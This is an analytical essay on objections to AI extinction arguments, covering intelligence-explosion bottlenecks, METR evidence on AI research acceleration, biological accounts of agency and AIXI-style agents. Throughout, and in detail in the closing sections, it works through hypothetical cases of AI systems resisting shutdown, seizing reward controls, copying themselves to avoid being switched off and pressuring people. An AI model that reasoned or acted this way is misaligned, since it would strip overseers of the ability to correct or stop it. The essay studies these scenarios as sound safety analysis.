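In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao makes a stronger claim about what an AI's surroundings must provide. He argues that "superintelligence" means nothing unless there is something it is like to be the system, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel used for conscious experience. In Rao's account, a child comes to have such experience because the world is orderly enough for the child to tell self from not-self. He thinks a robot might manage this too, since it has a location, a boundary and a body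 to protect, but a model trained on text and images from the internet cannot, because that material isn't about the world in the way that a child's field of vision is. He thinks GPT-3 had, at best, something like a dream.

He also doubts that anyone can measure progress towards superintelligence by counting parameters or the moves a program looks ahead. A printed bus timetable arguably looks a thousand moves ahead, but no one considers it dangerous. Replying to readers, he added that a system with a hundred times more computation than a human would not be a hundred times more of an agent. He thinks the returns level off and that humans are already close to that point.

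One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* objected that consciousness has very little to do with the usual fears about AI. A fuller version of this reply describes the danger as a search. A hypothetical computer examines an enormous number of robot designs, predicts what each would do to the world, and picks the one that comes closest to a target. The chosen design will be very good at hitting the target, and perhaps at persuading people to build it, whether or not the search is conscious. Evolution produces deadly viruses without experience or foresight. No real computer could examine so many designs one by one, and intelligence matters because it shortens the search.

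The reply succeeds against Rao's requirement of experience, since what a system does to people depends on its behaviour. It doesn't answer his doubt about returns on computation, which is an empirical claim. He is right that a rising number need not mean rising general ability. But his prediction about models trained on the internet has held up poorly, as the evidence below on long software tasks indicates. Part of the reason may be that developers no longer stop at training on text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. This is closer to the structured experience that Rao thought might work. He allowed that an AI with enough of it could raise a real alignment problem, though he thought this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

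### Whether the environment limits growth

Yudkowsky first answers the argument from high IQs by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, a list he borrows from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His better answer is that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it can't have contained much machinery that other people lack. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution could hardly select for such an ability, so complex abilities must be common to everyone. Differences between people are therefore poor evidence of what a very different mind could do.

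He then asks why Chollet's reasoning would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, environments and groups, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon. Chollet could say that culture makes the difference, since he thinks a clever human raised in the jungle is only "a hairless ape". But a chimpanzee raised in a city does not learn physics, so the brain must matter as well. The comparison undercuts Chollet's inference that better brains would change little because intelligence depends on its surroundings, though it doesn't prove that machines will surpass humans by a similar margin.

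The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence. But he points out that a simulated population of average humans that was larger and faster than the real one would speed up scientific discovery. Chollet's emphasis on civilisation therefore counts against his conclusion, because AI systems can be numerous. Genewein and colleagues consider what happens if AI never exceeds human level but the number of copies keeps growing. A thousand copies that multiplied tenfold each year would become a hundred million in five years, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*.

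A large population can still get stuck waiting for something. Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole becomes. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers do not. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. For the formula to give 50, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the researchers' time now. If waiting for experiments took up half of their time, research could never become more than twice as fast.

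The formula assumes that people go on working in the same way, but Yudkowsky expects that the fast researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. In his view, clever agents get round bottlenecks all the time, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when it might have run out of wheat in 1200. He also argues that something can have limits and still be dangerous, as a supernova is deadly even though its heat is finite.

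Yudkowsky and Chollet are closer on the pace of science than the rest of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear. He blames bureaucracy and expects a single unified agent to do better, though this is a guess. Chollet could just as plausibly say that discoveries get harder to make and that an AI would face the same difficulty. They disagree mostly about how much of research has to wait for results from the outside world.

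### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI research is the best place to look for evidence on this objection, because an intelligence explosion would begin there. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

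On another measure, progress looks linear. The best score on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The same kind of progress can therefore look exponential in hours and linear in index points, so Chollet's claim that improvement is linear means little without a specified unit. The increase from 6 to 14 points a year is more informative because it shows acceleration on a single scale.

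The gains are uneven, which partly supports Chollet. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI thus improves fastest where its surroundings give it quick and reliable feedback, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the lack of easy feedback seems to slow progress rather than stop it.

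Better performance on tasks does not by itself make research faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only one part of the work. Experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. By Amdahl's law, these speedups are consistent with engineering making up 35% to 44% of the process. If so, even instant engineering would make progress at most 1.8 times faster, unless AI also took over other parts of the work.

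In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Faster releases need not mean that capabilities are growing faster, because each new model might be a smaller step. Scientists using AI in this way is also the loop Chollet described, in which civilisation uses AI to improve AI.

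The strongest evidence against him is a METR study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

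Computing power is the most likely bottleneck, though recent evidence suggests that models can improve a great deal without much larger training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, since finding better algorithms requires experiments.

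Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If AI researchers had a fixed stock of chips, they would get less from such ideas than past progress suggests. Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time.

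The evidence supports Chollet's view that bottlenecks matter and that progress comes from people, machines and chips together. It gives much less support to his expectation that better AI would leave the pace of this progress essentially unchanged. There is also no sign of a limit near the human level, which would weaken the extinction argument most. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

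### Whether AI will go on depending on humans

AI could become far more capable than people and still need them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare humans and AI to species in an ecosystem. They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence isn't the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

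They think none of these routes is open to AI at present. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much it affects the climate. A superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humans, because it would see that it needed them as they need the plants that make oxygen. This would change only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and power plants. Richards and colleagues think that is a long way off, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each major step towards it. They call extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely, but not impossible.

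Their argument relies on the picture of an agent that other critics reject. It assumes that a superintelligence would understand what it needs and protect it, which is instrumental convergence applied to human beings. As they acknowledge, the protection would last only as long as the need. It also might not cover everyone. People depend on plants and still clear forests, and an AI that needed ten million technicians would not have this reason to preserve the other eight billion people. The Devonian example also offers little reassurance, since the plants caused a mass extinction without hostility or a plan.

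Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence could get resources without anyone's consent. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, sway public opinion and break into military or industrial networks. It could also copy itself to many places and embed itself in power grids, which would make it hard and very costly to shut down.

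This is convincing about control but less so about dependence. An AI with stolen money would still have to pay people to mine copper and repair power lines. People could no longer refuse, but the AI would still need them alive. The argument for extinction also needs a step in which machines take over the physical work. One way would be to fully automate the existing economy. Yudkowsky suggests a shorter way, in which an AI learns to design proteins well enough to build its own biological machinery and then has little use for the human economy. How soon either could happen is an engineering question that AI's being embedded in the world does not settle.

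Swoboda and colleagues consider checkpoints before superintelligence more promising, but they see two difficulties. People may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competing companies may not agree to stop. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to pause for six months, no leading company did.

By late 2026, leading developers were themselves discussing checkpoints of this kind. As Kaplan recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what a model learns in its second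 stage of training, so a system could become considerably more capable without getting closer to the limit.

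## The objection that machines lack the agency of living things

The philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that even an AI that outperformed every engineer and general would not want anything, because only living things have goals of their own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) describes three differences between organisms and algorithms and concludes that AI "agents" are not agents and will not become agents within the present approach to AI. Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an unaligned AI will operate freely outside the computing environment its makers set up. His argument challenges Carlsmith's fourth premise, in which AI systems do damage because they have the wrong objectives.

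Jaeger uses "agency" in a biological sense. An organism is an agent because it sets its own goals, the first of which is to stay alive, and acts on them in ways that suit its surroundings. A bacterium does this when it swims towards food and away from toxins. Jaeger's definition doesn't require thought or intention, so it includes bacteria, but it excludes language models because they don't set their own goals.

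### Jaeger's three differences

The first difference is autopoiesis, the capacity of a living system to produce and maintain itself. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The cell's regulated internal chemistry lets these molecules fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane and the channels that control what enters and leaves. That control maintains the internal chemistry, so each process depends on the others. A candle flame also needs a steady supply of energy, but it doesn't use that energy to build the things that keep it burning.

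Jaeger thinks goals come from self-maintenance. A cell that stops maintaining itself dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Software doesn't have to do anything to continue existing, and people can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works. Its goals have to come from outside, so in his view an algorithm always acts on someone else's behalf. Even a language model that learns from raw text does so because people chose the text and set it the task of completing sentences.

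Jaeger also argues that organisms have a kind of embodiment that computers lack. Engineers separate software from hardware as completely as they can so that one machine can run many programs, but cells have no such separation. Genes specify enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes. A protein gets its working shape by folding inside the cell, a physical process that the genes do not encode. Bennett's formal enactivism also rejects the split between software and hardware, but Jaeger uses that rejection to argue that algorithms cannot act in the world as organisms do. He thinks putting a program in a robot would not change this, because engineers would still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. To be embodied like a cell, the program would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals.

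Finally, organisms live in what the statistician L. J. Savage called a large world, while algorithms operate in a small one. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, a target and a set of allowed moves. Chess is a small world despite its astronomical number of possible games, because the rules define the legal moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this, because it must first limit its search to what is relevant, but finding out what is relevant requires another limited search, and so on without end. Organisms escape this regress because they need to survive, which makes some things matter to them. He therefore expects algorithms to reason, learn and solve well-defined problems, but not to set their own goals, use common sense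 or cope with ambiguity.

Jaeger restated the argument in terms of judgement in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview. He says that people began to equate intelligence with problem solving only around the Second World War. Earlier writers thought rationality was mainly good judgement, which includes deciding which problems are worth solving. He thinks a computer can't judge because nothing is good or bad for it. He bases this conclusion on the design of present computers, not on experiments, and says a device with a radically different design might have judgement, though he does not expect one soon. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he adds that living and non-living things differ in how they are organised, not in what they are made of. A ship's planks have fixed jobs, so a carpenter can replace them like for like, but a neuron's behaviour depends on its history and its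 neighbours, so nobody can list everything it does and build an equivalent.

### Mortality and motivation

One version of the objection holds that motivation comes from mortality. *Robots* (2022) raises the question of whether a being that didn't have to die would care about anything. A computer with electricity can sit idle forever, and it doesn't resist when the power goes off. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), Inman Harvey discusses mortality in connection with existential risk. He divides AI's methods into those inspired by computation and those inspired by cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and credits the cybernetic approach with making deep learning possible. But he thinks researchers still see AI's purpose as making tools for people, and tools have no motivations of their own. Since "the robots could not care less",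 he concludes that any risk of them taking over is the fault of human users alone.

However, a system can act to avoid death without caring about it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows how ideal agents like AIXI can represent their own death. The probabilities such an agent assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that no observation will come. Receiving no more observations is equivalent to entering a death state in which every reward is zero, so the agent tries to avoid death if its other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

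Suppose that ten cycles remain and each would bring a reward of 0.5. Survival is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent tries to survive. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, survival is worth −5 and the agent tries to die, although it would still rank any two lives of equal length in the same order. Nobody can build such an agent, and it is Cartesian, so we can't use the result to predict how real machines will behave. But the result refutes the general claim that only a living thing could have a reason to preserve itself. It also gives some support to Harvey's side, since whether the agent tries to survive depends on the numbers its designer chose.

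### Agency as a status that people grant

Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025) draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant to something when they hold it answerable for what it does, not a property of an individual. They cite an experiment in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent while others did not. They therefore call it nonsensical to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", as many researchers on AI risk do. They suspect that such talk suits companies, which can blame the "agent" when their product fails. They suggest testing whether people treat an AI as an agent by asking users whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return.

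This is a useful warning about who bears the consequences of accidents, but Timaite and Castelle's account of agency is compatible with the extinction argument. They divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and can recognise rights and duties to act. Only accountability depends directly on what other people grant, so an AI could become more flexible in all three ways without their permission. Timaite and Castelle would say that flexibility may belong to people and machines jointly, as with a self-driving car and the person behind the wheel, but a joint capacity can also grow. A very flexible system that is accountable to nobody is close to the danger described in the extinction argument.

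### Hossaini's reversal

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini (2025), an engineering researcher at King's College London, starts from a similar view of biology but reaches a more alarming conclusion. He agrees that today's machines pursue only goals that people assign them. He also thinks intelligence does not motivate behaviour, so an intelligence explosion would not by itself turn a tool into a free agent. But evolution produced agency in bacteria long before it produced intelligence, so machines might also acquire agency without being very intelligent. He considers this a more plausible threat than superintelligence.

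Hossaini uses a definition from systems biology, in which an agent captures energy, uses it to maintain itself, and reproduces. Some machines already achieve a lot with simple means. Researchers found that bees can solve number tasks without any concept of number, by flying past objects in a particular way, and that a digital model of the bees could do the same. In 1998, a simple neural network in a crude robot learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, partly because its limited vision and movement made the task easier. Hossaini argues that if a machine like this could also make its own replacements, it could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels and do great harm without intelligence. He proposes engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use to detect unexpected agency in digital networks, and containment plans modelled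 on epidemiology.

None of his examples reproduces itself, and making all its own parts would be far harder for a robot than avoiding walls. An energy audit could also miss a dangerous AI that ran on electricity its owners willingly paid for. Carlsmith worries most about AI that could outwit the people trying to stop it, which a mindless invader could not do. Hossaini's threat is therefore more like a plague than a takeover, unless the machines are also intelligent, which his definition allows.

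### A dilemma for the objection

Either agency requires a living body or engineers can build it into machines, and the objection has trouble in both cases.

If agency requires a living body, no ordinary AI system is an agent, but such a system might still plan, acquire resources and resist interference. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, use models of the physical world, choose among tasks without direct human intervention, and outperform people at complicated planning, but he denies that the purposes are their own. Yet a goal that comes from outside the system can still be one that nobody intended. In Carlsmith's maze example, the engineers controlled all of the training and could still end up with the wrong goal. The extinction argument requires a similar mismatch in a much more capable system, whether or not the system invented the goal itself.

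Acquiring resources and resisting interference could then be means to such a goal. *Moral zombies* criticises the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for claiming that AIs will develop "drives" to protect themselves and gain resources. It calls the word misleading because "drives" suggests a felt pull, like hunger. But it accepts that people can program instrumental goals into an AI, and that algorithms might find new and more efficient ways to do their tasks. A program that copied itself to a second computer because its plan required it to keep running would be resisting shutdown, whether or not it felt anything. Jaeger adds that software can affect the world only through its users or through hardware that others provide. That is a weak barrier, because Carlsmith counts persuasion among the skills that give an AI power, and people often connect software to hardware on purpose.

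Jaeger's claim about large worlds could weaken the extinction argument more, because it predicts that AI systems will fail at certain tasks. If no algorithm can handle ill-defined problems, AI will not beat the best humans at politics or war, and the argument may fail at its first premise. Recent evidence mostly counts against this. Models are weaker at tasks that are hard to score, as Jaeger would expect, but METR found them improving at these too. In July 2026, Jaeger said in the Brain Inspired interview that models had recently been reaching a plateau, but the time horizons METR published that November show rapid growth. Jaeger could reply that any task an algorithm can do must have belonged to a small world all along, though small worlds would then include more and more of the work that brings power.

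Jaeger's regress also has a way out, which he describes himself. A bacterium never had to reason about whether food was relevant, because bacteria that didn't respond to it died out. Like evolution, training a neural network involves trial and error, and it might stop the regress in the same way. Jaeger would answer that people choose the training data and the target, so what counts as relevant still comes from them. Even if he is right, the system may be able to pick out what matters for a task, which is all it needs to plan.

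If engineers can build agency into machines, the objection holds only for present designs. Jaeger notes that researchers have long been able to simulate self-producing systems on computers, though he thinks a simulation always leaves something out. He regards chips modelled on nervous systems as a tiny first step towards hardware that is not separate from its software. He also predicts that true artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. A machine with agency might be more dangerous than current AI. *Robots* predicts that robots with needs would look for energy, repair themselves and find ways to reproduce.

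Critics disagree about how soon this could happen. Jaeger says nobody is working on hardware that makes and maintains itself, while Hossaini says engineers around the world are developing self-fuelling machines. Both could be right, since it is much easier for a machine to find fuel than to make all its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that scientists still can't build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. People may therefore be safe from living machines for a long time, but this half of the dilemma doesn't address the risk from machines that aren't alive.

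López-Díaz and Gershenson also question whether agency is all or nothing. They work in the same biological tradition as Jaeger, but they warn against treating agency as something that comes with life and needs no further explanation. They separate four conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that keep it going
- goal-directedness, in which it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive
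- agency proper, in which it anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings
- open-endedness, in which it changes what it is able to do and what counts as success.

They do not think that having a purpose of one's own is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. They think researchers can test artificial systems for particular capacities. A machine might anticipate very well but be unable to repair itself, and anticipation matters more to the extinction argument than self-repair does.

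### Whether the dispute is about a word

Much of this can look like an argument over the definition of "agent", since two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that current language models are not agents, while other philosophers define agency by behaviour, a standard that is easier to meet. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise does not require an agent to have mental states like a human's.

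In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger answers that concepts are tools, and that researchers should choose the ones that help with the job at hand. A definition based only on behaviour hides a difference between organisms and machines that biologists need to explain. It also causes practical problems. He predicts that companies that replace employees with AI will find that it has no judgement and can't take responsibility, and will then keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. This is a good reply to the charge that he chose a definition just to get the conclusion he wanted.

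Jaeger's biological definition of agency doesn't help him much against the extinction argument, though, because forecasting harm is a different task. By his own standard, the right concept for that task would sort systems by what they are likely to do to people. A biological definition would count a harmless bacterium as an agent but exclude a capable planner with a bad objective. Defenders of the argument could stop calling the planner an agent and still describe it, and some state the risk without mentioning agents at all.

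### Where a machine's goals would come from

The biological critics make a stronger argument when they ask where a machine would get its goals. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that people who expect AI to preserve itself are exploiting an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals' goals ultimately come from evolution, which favoured whatever helped their genes to spread. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that much speculation about AI assumes it will behave like an organism, even though organisms evolved and engineers make AI. This difference in origin weakens any argument that AI will want to live because every animal does.

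This objection leaves intact the argument from planning, which holds that survival is useful for whatever else the system is trying to achieve. But that argument only works if the system has a goal that is long-lasting and far-reaching enough for survival to help achieve it. A living thing would have such a goal automatically. A machine would have to get one from its instructions, its training, or perhaps competition among AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by Hendrycks that natural selection could produce selfish machines, since selection is not limited to carbon-based things. Each of these sources could also produce a system that does its task and then stops, with no reason to keep running.

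## The reply that the dangerous agents are embedded ones

A lasting goal gives a system a reason to survive only if the system can tell that its survival is at stake. AIXI, as Hutter defined it, arguably cannot, and some of the people most worried about extinction pointed this out before Chollet, Bennett or Jaeger published their objections. They concluded that a Cartesian agent like AIXI was the wrong thing to build or fear.

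Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) presents this view as a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob B, whose objections are partly Yudkowsky's and partly Bensinger's own. Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, was arguing with researchers who took AIXI as the ideal for engineers to approximate, not with critics of the extinction argument. But his conclusion also answers those critics, who say that the fear of AI comes from imagining a mind outside the world, because the agents that worried him were ones that could understand that they were inside it.

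### What goes wrong for a Cartesian agent

If engineers connected something like AIXI to a robot arm, it might consider dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it. Every hypothesis it has is a program that keeps producing observations, so it predicts what it will see next without considering that it might see nothing. Rob Bensinger says that if it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls. If it has noticed that grit on the camera lens spoils its view, it may expect smashing the camera to improve the view. It may even expect to lift heavier things once its clumsy body is gone. Bensinger calls this failure "immortalism".

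Giving such an agent more information about its hardware would not solve this problem. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reads the transistors of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's readings very well. But its definition assumes that it will calculate every future action from an intact memory, so it cannot represent the possibility that a blow to the chips will corrupt that memory or change how it chooses. People learn from other people's injuries because they know they are the same kind of thing, but AIXItl could not learn this way from watching an anvil crush an identical machine, which it would treat as just another event on its camera.

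For the same reason, AIXItl can't recognize the value of improving itself. An agent must understand that its processor does its thinking before it can want a faster one for the right reason. Engineers could reward AIXItl for hardware changes that looked like upgrades, but it would then learn which changes they reward, and might not help them find upgrades they hadn't thought of. Rob B concludes that even the best Cartesian agents "wouldn't undergo intelligence explosions".

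Bensinger also objects that AIXI cares only about its inputs, which he calls "preference solipsism". Given enough time, it would work out that the best way to get reward is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. This is close to the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, and it is hard to reconcile with Rob B's claim that Cartesian agents are not plausible candidates for unfriendly AI. Immortalism and a lack of self-improvement make an agent weaker, but caring only about its inputs gives it a motive to take control from people. Wyeth and Hutter likewise write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

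Rob B can still argue that such an agent would have bad motives but destroy itself before it achieved much. One reader of the dialogue remarked that a suicidally foolish AIXI is "only a waste of money". However, an agent that can't improve itself might build other machines instead. Rob B says that if AIXI were building AIs to operate in its environment, it would soon learn not to make them Cartesian. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that embedded agents are more dangerous, but weaker reason to think that Cartesian ones would be harmless.

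### A shutdown example

A made-up case shows how the two kinds of agent differ. An agent gets 1 unit of reward per step and has 100 steps left. Engineers will permanently switch it off after step 10 unless it spends 5 steps preventing them, during which it earns nothing.

An embedded agent understands that its rewards end when its computer stops. It gets 10 for accepting the switch-off and 95 for preventing it, so it resists. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence to do so. A Cartesian agent that expects its rewards to continue after the switch-off expects 100 for accepting it and 95 for preventing it, so it does nothing to stop the engineers.

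The Cartesian agent is harmless here only because it is almost certain of its mistake. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to its rewards continuing as before, and suppose that otherwise they stop. It resists if

$$10 + 90p < 95$$

which is true whenever $p$ is below about 0.944. An agent that is 90% sure its rewards will continue expects 91 from accepting the switch-off, so it resists just as an embedded agent would. If prevention took only one step instead of five, a doubt of slightly more than 1% would be enough. Anyone who wanted to rely on immortalism for safety would have to keep the agent from ever doubting it.

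### Whether AIXI could learn the danger

Much of the dialogue is about whether training could give AIXI such a doubt. Xia proposes that a human punish it a little as it approaches a cliff, and more as it gets closer. Rob B sees three difficulties:

- AIXI would learn what its trainers think is deadly, so it would ignore any danger that it expected them to miss.
- Mild punishments near the edge would not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information might jump to find out.
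- AIXI would notice that the punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and would try the cliff again when nobody was there.

Xia then proposes adding programs that can stop to AIXI's hypotheses. Rob B replies that a program that matches the past and then stops is longer than one that matches the past and continues, so AIXI will always give it less weight. This is true of the shortest programs, but the difference in weight may be too small to stop AIXI from resisting in the shutdown example. Suppose only two programs fit the past, and the one that stops at the switch-off is 4 bits longer. Its weight is then 1/16 of the other's, which gives it a probability of 1/17, or about 5.9%. Accepting the switch-off is worth about 94.7, less than resisting is worth, so the agent resists. If the program is 5 bits longer instead, its probability falls to about 3% and the agent accepts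 the switch-off.

Four bits is very little code for describing when the observations should stop, but a program that already models the agent's computer in detail may not need much more. One reader argued that such a program would need extra code to keep the observations coming after the computer was gone, which would make the immortalist hypothesis the longer one. Another replied that every program AIXI gives much weight to already has to treat that computer as special, because the observations come from there. Neither offered a proof. Since the length of a program depends on the choice of universal machine, as Leike and Hutter's results illustrate, there may be no general answer to which hypothesis is shorter.

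AIXI might also learn to protect its computer without any idea of death. A reader imagined it discovering a machine whose outputs always match its own actions. It could make a trivial change to the machine, see the effect, and infer that its choices reach the world only through that machine. If the machine broke, AIXI would expect to keep observing a world it could no longer influence. In the shutdown example, if it expected half the usual reward after losing that influence, accepting the switch-off would be worth 55, so it would resist. Someone replied in the same discussion that AIXI could learn all this but would treat the machine as a tool, like a shovel, and be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. That seems right, but people can be very careful with a tool they can't replace.

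Another reader reported that Hutter did not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, because an agent could form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write. This could well keep a robot away from anvils, but it may not be enough for self-improvement, since watching an arm move reveals little about how changing the processor would affect which movements the robot chooses.

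### Death as the end of observations

AIXI's defenders can also answer more directly that its definition already allows for death. Some of the programs among its hypotheses loop forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify them all. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, treats the shortfall as the chance of death and gives death a value of zero. An agent that expects to die when it is switched off compares 10 with 95 and resists, even though it is still Cartesian.

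Negative rewards reverse the choice here too. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes an ordinary step worth −1 and each step spent on prevention worth −2. Accepting the switch-off is then worth −10 and preventing it is worth −105, so the agent accepts. The subtraction matters because the value of death stays at zero while every reward falls.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that the sign of the rewards has this effect for an agent called AIμ, which knows exactly how its environment works and has an action available that leads to certain death. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it cannot learn from its own death, the only event that would count as evidence for a risky world. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to a world where each step carries a 10% risk of death and a world where no step does. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the probability it gives the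 risky world falls to about 26% after it survives 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk is.

AIXI can still believe that a different path would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on avoiding cliffs forever. An agent's attitude to being switched off could therefore depend on its history. An agent that engineers often paused and restarted would learn that its observations always come back, while one they had never switched off would keep whatever suspicion of switch-offs it started with.

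Martin, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They admit that such an agent would itself be a risk and that designing a safe way for it to die would be hard. For example, an agent that lost a point at every step and could not reach its off switch would have a reason to frighten people into switching it off.

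### Three ways to treat the missing probability

All of this depends on treating the shortfall as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. A program can get stuck for reasons unrelated to the agent's death. They discuss two alternatives. One is to ignore the programs that have stopped producing predictions and scale up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. The other is to treat the shortfall as ignorance. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, and an agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know assumes the worst one.

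In the shutdown example, suppose that nearly all the weight is on programs that stop producing output at the switch-off, and that the rest predict the usual rewards. The table gives the approximate value of accepting the switch-off and of preventing it. In the second column, the rewards are 1 for an ordinary step and 0 for a step spent on prevention. In the third column, they are −1 and −2.

| Treatment of the shortfall | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of −1 and −2 |
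|---|---|---|
| Ignore the silent programs | Accept 100, prevent 95: accepts | Accept −100, prevent −105: accepts |
| Count it as death, worth 0 | Accept 10, prevent 95: resists | Accept −10, prevent −105: accepts |
| Assume the worst continuation | Accept 10, prevent 95: resists | Accept −190, prevent −105: resists |

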